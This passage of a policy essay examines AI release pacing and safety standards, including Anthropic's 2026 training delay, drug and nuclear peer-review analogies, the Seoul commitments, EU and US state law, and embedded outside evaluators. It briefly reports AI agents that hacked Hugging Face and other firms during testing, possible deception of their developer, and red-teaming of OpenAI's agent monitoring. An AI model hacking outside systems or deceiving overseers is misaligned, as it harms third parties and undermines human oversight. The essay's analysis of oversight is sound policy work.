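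In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and stronger security for the model's weights. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

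The six-week delay should have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic can continue other research and improve its methods while the large training run waits.

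Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. The project expects these repeated waits to matter more than the one-time training delay if the company continues them while AI progress accelerates. In that case, they would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

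These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. They also measure the benefit to the world, but Anthropic's own loss matters more for judging whether competition has weakened its caution. A six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead, even if it barely changes when dangerous models appear.

Outsiders can't easily verify how much the delay set Anthropic back. In a reply to StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay set it back much less than six weeks. Amodei's public explanation makes misrepresenting the setback risky, since employees would know the truth and could expose it.

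Anthropic also slowed down when it was in a good position to do so. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slower progress, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A leader might favor a slower race because it preserves its lead. Karnofsky, by contrast, argues that the company that is ahead is the most believable one to propose a slowdown, because nobody can accuse it of stalling to catch up.

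*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example requires it to stay near the front, which encourages its rivals to go faster too. Its safeguards could therefore spread through the industry while developers have less time to improve them.

Anthropic's caution would face a harder test if it fell behind a less careful developer and had a dangerous model ready to sell. Its old policy implied that it would wait unless it used the exception, while the current one leaves the decision to its leaders. Anthropic's behavior in 2026 shows that it will sometimes slow down without being obliged to, but it hasn't yet had to decide whether to do so while behind a competitor.

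## Whether standards can bring release practice together

Anthropic stopped promising to pause partly because its rivals might not pause too. A standard that every developer followed would remove that reason, as long as each could see that the others were complying. Drug regulators and nuclear operators have built standards that changed what companies do. AI companies have mostly agreed on which documents to publish, but nearly every rule still lets each company set its own limit on how dangerous a model can be.

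### How practices converge

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) identified three pressures that make organizations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organization depends on, usually a government but sometimes a customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because companies that don't know what works tend to copy those that seem successful. Normative pressure comes largely from shared professional training, which gives staff at different companies the same idea of proper conduct.

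OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, before any law required them to, so imitation is a likely explanation. Professional ties probably helped too, since safety researchers move between these companies. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) describes a similar case in which a bank copied practices from prestigious firms and from firms where its executives had worked.

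One jurisdiction's rules can also spread abroad when companies want access to its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European Union's influence of this kind the "Brussels effect". A company has to follow EU rules to sell in Europe, and it may then follow them everywhere because a single version of its product is cheaper.

Whether a European rule changes AI releases elsewhere depends on what it regulates. A requirement to test a model during training would affect users in every country, because no company trains a separate frontier model for Europe. A rule about the finished product might affect only Europeans. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld from EU users some Llama models that could process images.

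Convergence is less certain than the theory implies. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that most studies assume convergence and few test for it. One study found that American colleges' programs became less alike over time, and another found that British public organizations mostly complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice.

### Adopting a standard without changing practice

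A company can also adopt a standard on paper and carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. An AI developer might create a safety committee because regulators expect one, but show it each model only two days before launch. Decoupling works only while outsiders trust the paperwork, so a company that does it has a reason to avoid inspection.

A gap between formal procedures and actual practice isn't always permanent. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research on American equal-employment laws, which led organizations to create new offices and procedures first and change their practices later. The organizations also had considerable influence over what counted as compliance.

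Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether 16 companies had kept the same eight promises to the US government. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence on each. The average score was 53%, but OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54% (17 × 16 / 5). Some of the zeros are unfair, since a few of these companies mostly don't develop models, and others may have had good reason to keep their security measures secret.

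The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety. Membership may have spread good practice, but the members are also large companies with more staff to write reports. Wang and colleagues measured disclosure only after the promises, so they can't show whether the promises changed anything.

### Drug testing

Until the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe, the United States and Japan often had to repeat tests and rewrite its application for each. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from all three places founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. Their experts draft each guideline together, and after public consultation each regulator adopts the final version into its own system.

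ICH members share test methods and paperwork. Under one guideline, about 1,500 people should normally try a long-term drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. Another guideline shortened the usual long-term toxicity study in rodents from 12 months to six. Since the early 2000s, companies have also been able to use a common structure for their applications.

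Approval decisions stayed national. American and European regulators can agree on how to measure a drug's risk of blood clots but disagree about whether to accept it, as they did over roxadustat. Each country also decides what it will pay for a drug.

Companies comply because a regulator can refuse an application that lacks the expected tests. They also save money by running a trial only once. The cautious choice is therefore also the profitable one, which is less often true when an AI company decides whether to delay a launch.

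There is strong evidence that ICH changed drug tests and applications, because anyone can compare the requirements before and after. ICH's effect on patients is harder to establish. Japanese patients still waited years longer than Americans for many new drugs in the 2000s, and the delay shrank after Japan's agency hired more reviewers. China's regulator joined ICH in 2017, so countries with very different political systems can share test methods.

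### Nuclear peer review

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sets operating standards and inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies. It also circulates reports on equipment failures and near misses so that staff at other plants can learn from them.

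INPO grades each nuclear plant but keeps the grades from the public. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO revealed them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant faced his peers. The industry's insurer also took the grades into account when setting premiums.

A government regulator backed this system. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but peer pressure alone had little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and its top executives soon left.

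Licensing and legal penalties stayed with the federal regulator, and each company still ran its own plants. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the federal regulator had also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators had gained experience, so INPO's work doesn't explain all of the improvement. Its reviews also missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors found a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid in 2002.

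In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It copied the peer reviews and exchange of accident reports used by the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Countries kept their own plant designs, licensing and penalties, and no single regulator or insurer backed WANO. Operators took part mainly because another disaster anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere.

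Emergency reactor shutdowns fell worldwide in WANO's first two decades, although better equipment and national rules also contributed. TEPCO was a member when its Fukushima plant melted down in 2011. WANO's reviews had focused on how staff operated plants, not on whether a plant could survive a tsunami. WANO later widened its reviews to cover severe accidents and promised to review every plant more often.

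| | What members shared | What stayed outside the system | Why companies complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICH | Test methods and application format | Approval and prices | Regulators required it, and it saved money |
| INPO | Operating standards, inspections, accident reports | Licensing and legal penalties | Pressure from peers, an insurer and a regulator |
| WANO | Peer reviews and accident reports | Licensing, plant design and penalties | Peer pressure and fear of another disaster |

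AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' incentives, since a catastrophe caused by one developer would probably bring strict rules for all. But most American nuclear companies were regional monopolies in 1979, so unlike AI companies, they could tell one another about their failures without losing customers.

### The Seoul commitments

The AI industry's broadest agreement dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and was due to publish them by early 2025.

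Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, 12 published a framework and six, three of them Chinese, published nothing comparable. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the other two were IBM, which only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concluded that the published commitments were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. Four of the leading companies have since weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause, although the Seoul text still contains one.

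Signing was also a poor predictor of what developers did later. Mistral signed but had no framework two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek set its own conditions for publishing weights without ever signing.

Governments have not set a common standard. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds. Özcan and colleagues note that the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced only a general declaration, which the United States and Britain did not sign.

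### European and American law

The EU's AI Act puts more pressure on companies because it is binding. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Kroet (2025) counted 26 initial signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Mistral. The Commission also lists Anthropic as a signatory, and says that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

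Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation, but it still has to obey the Act. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba took no public position. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The Code requires release thresholds but doesn't specify where to set them. According to passages METR quotes, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Two companies could therefore follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about the same model, though each would have to explain its decision to the Commission.

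The first serious test of these rules is the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over accidents during testing (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Fines can reach 3% of annual sales, or €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales.

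Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that, because the Act exempts research, some lawyers doubt it covers these accidents. If they are right, companies could follow every European release rule while facing little oversight of what their models do before release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set a threshold itself or forbid any particular release. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027 and likewise rely mainly on disclosure. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

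The states also require companies to report serious incidents. New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days, although both allow only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A company that operates in both states will probably build its procedures around New York's deadline, so the stricter rule may become common practice.

The California and New York laws define an incident more narrowly than the word suggests. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

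### OpenAI's separate document for the law

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. The company kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

The law seems to have changed what OpenAI wrote. The new document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which has its own category in the Preparedness Framework. It also counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far less than the framework requires. OpenAI's survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's index showed no written duty to notify any outside body about incidents, but the new document describes how the company will report them when the law requires it.

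The effect on releases may be smaller. OpenAI copied its threshold for biological weapons almost word for word from the Preparedness Framework. For manipulation, it set no threshold and said monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

Having two documents could also limit what the law can enforce. California requires a company to comply with its published framework, and OpenAI has named the new document as that framework. If OpenAI broke a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that the promise was voluntary. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, so having two documents may become normal. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that faced fines for breaking any promise might make fewer promises.

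### Chinese and international standards

China has the clearest numerical threshold for release, but it mainly concerns content. Under China's security standard for generative AI services, companies must test a model on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. Regulators use the standard when companies register a public service before launch.

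Most of the risks on the standard's list involve political content, discrimination or violations of people's rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The standard does show that a government can enforce a numerical limit when it can define a wrong answer, but wrong answers are harder to define for catastrophic risk.

International technical standards focus more on process than on limits. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, and an auditor can certify that a company follows it, but it doesn't specify which models are too dangerous to release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the main international AI risk standards were written for narrower systems than today's frontier models.

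Standards define even the word "risk" differently. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives. Under that definition, a company could count lost sales or a delayed launch as a risk. A guide for safety standards defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

| Rule | Does it require a release threshold? | Who sets the level? |
|---|---|---|
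| Seoul commitments | Yes, but voluntary | Each company |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Each company, supervised by the Commission |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No, mainly disclosure and reporting | Each company |
| China's generative AI standard | Yes, mainly for content | The standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, only a management process | Each company |

### Proposals from 2026

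Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in 2026. ICH's experience suggests that such a body should begin with shared tests, because governments and companies can agree on how to measure a danger before they agree on how much of it to accept. INPO's history suggests that the body would also need a regulator, an insurer or a large customer to act on the results.

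Outside evaluators have begun working inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations can publish independently but may have to delay publication.

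Having evaluators compare a company's policy with what its staff do is the most direct remedy for decoupling. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) runs when the investigation began. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models.

But the evaluators can't block a release, and a company that dislikes their findings could end the arrangement. They also depend on staff feeling free to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have discouraged that. A law that guaranteed access would reduce both problems.

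Britain wants a broader agreement between governments. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" in November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The proposed principles cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents, but so far they include no threshold for release. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the plan a wider reach than European law but makes a strict rule harder to agree on.

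China has set up its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in Shanghai in July 2026. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank that China launched a decade earlier. The new organization aims to help developing countries gain access to AI, which could also spread Chinese standards, but it isn't designed to decide which models are safe to publish.

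### Obstacles and replies

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so a joint promise to delay dangerous models could be illegal. The Associated Press reported that subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

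Companies can avoid much of this danger by sharing information about risks rather than launch plans. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that members had used the agreement, but did not say which members or what they had shared. A limit set by law would avoid the problem more completely, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

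Open weights are harder to contain, because a model that a company publishes legally in one country is soon available in all of them. Cheung and Wang note that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that covered only closed weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to apply.

Standards can still work if they apply before publication, since few companies can train a frontier model. The EU's Code, for example, encourages developers of open models to add safeguards before release. But it has little influence over developers that don't need the European market, so an effective standard for open weights would need Chinese support.

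Rivalry between blocs makes that support less likely. The United States accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, and governments may prefer standards that help their own industries. But countries with different values can still use the same tests. American and Chinese drug regulators use many of the same methods while making their own decisions, and AI testers could do the same. They would have to keep the most sensitive tests secret, because a detailed test for biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon.

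A common rule may also be too weak to matter. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's and removed the ban. This gave companies more consistent rules, but the ban had been the only release threshold in the three state laws.

Suppose five developers accept risks of 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 3% per release, which add up to 6%. A voluntary limit that all five would sign has to be at least 3%, so it changes nothing. A legal limit of 2% would reduce the total to 5% if the four more careful developers kept their own standards. If all five moved to 2%, the total would rise to 10%. When every developer moves to the limit, the total falls only if the limit is below their current average of 1.2%.

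INPO avoided some of this problem by grading plants against the industry's best practice instead of the legal minimum, so a company that merely obeyed the law could still get a poor grade. AI evaluators could similarly publish how far each developer exceeds the minimum. Customers and insurers would then have a reason to reward the most careful developers, who would have less reason to lower their standards to the legal minimum.
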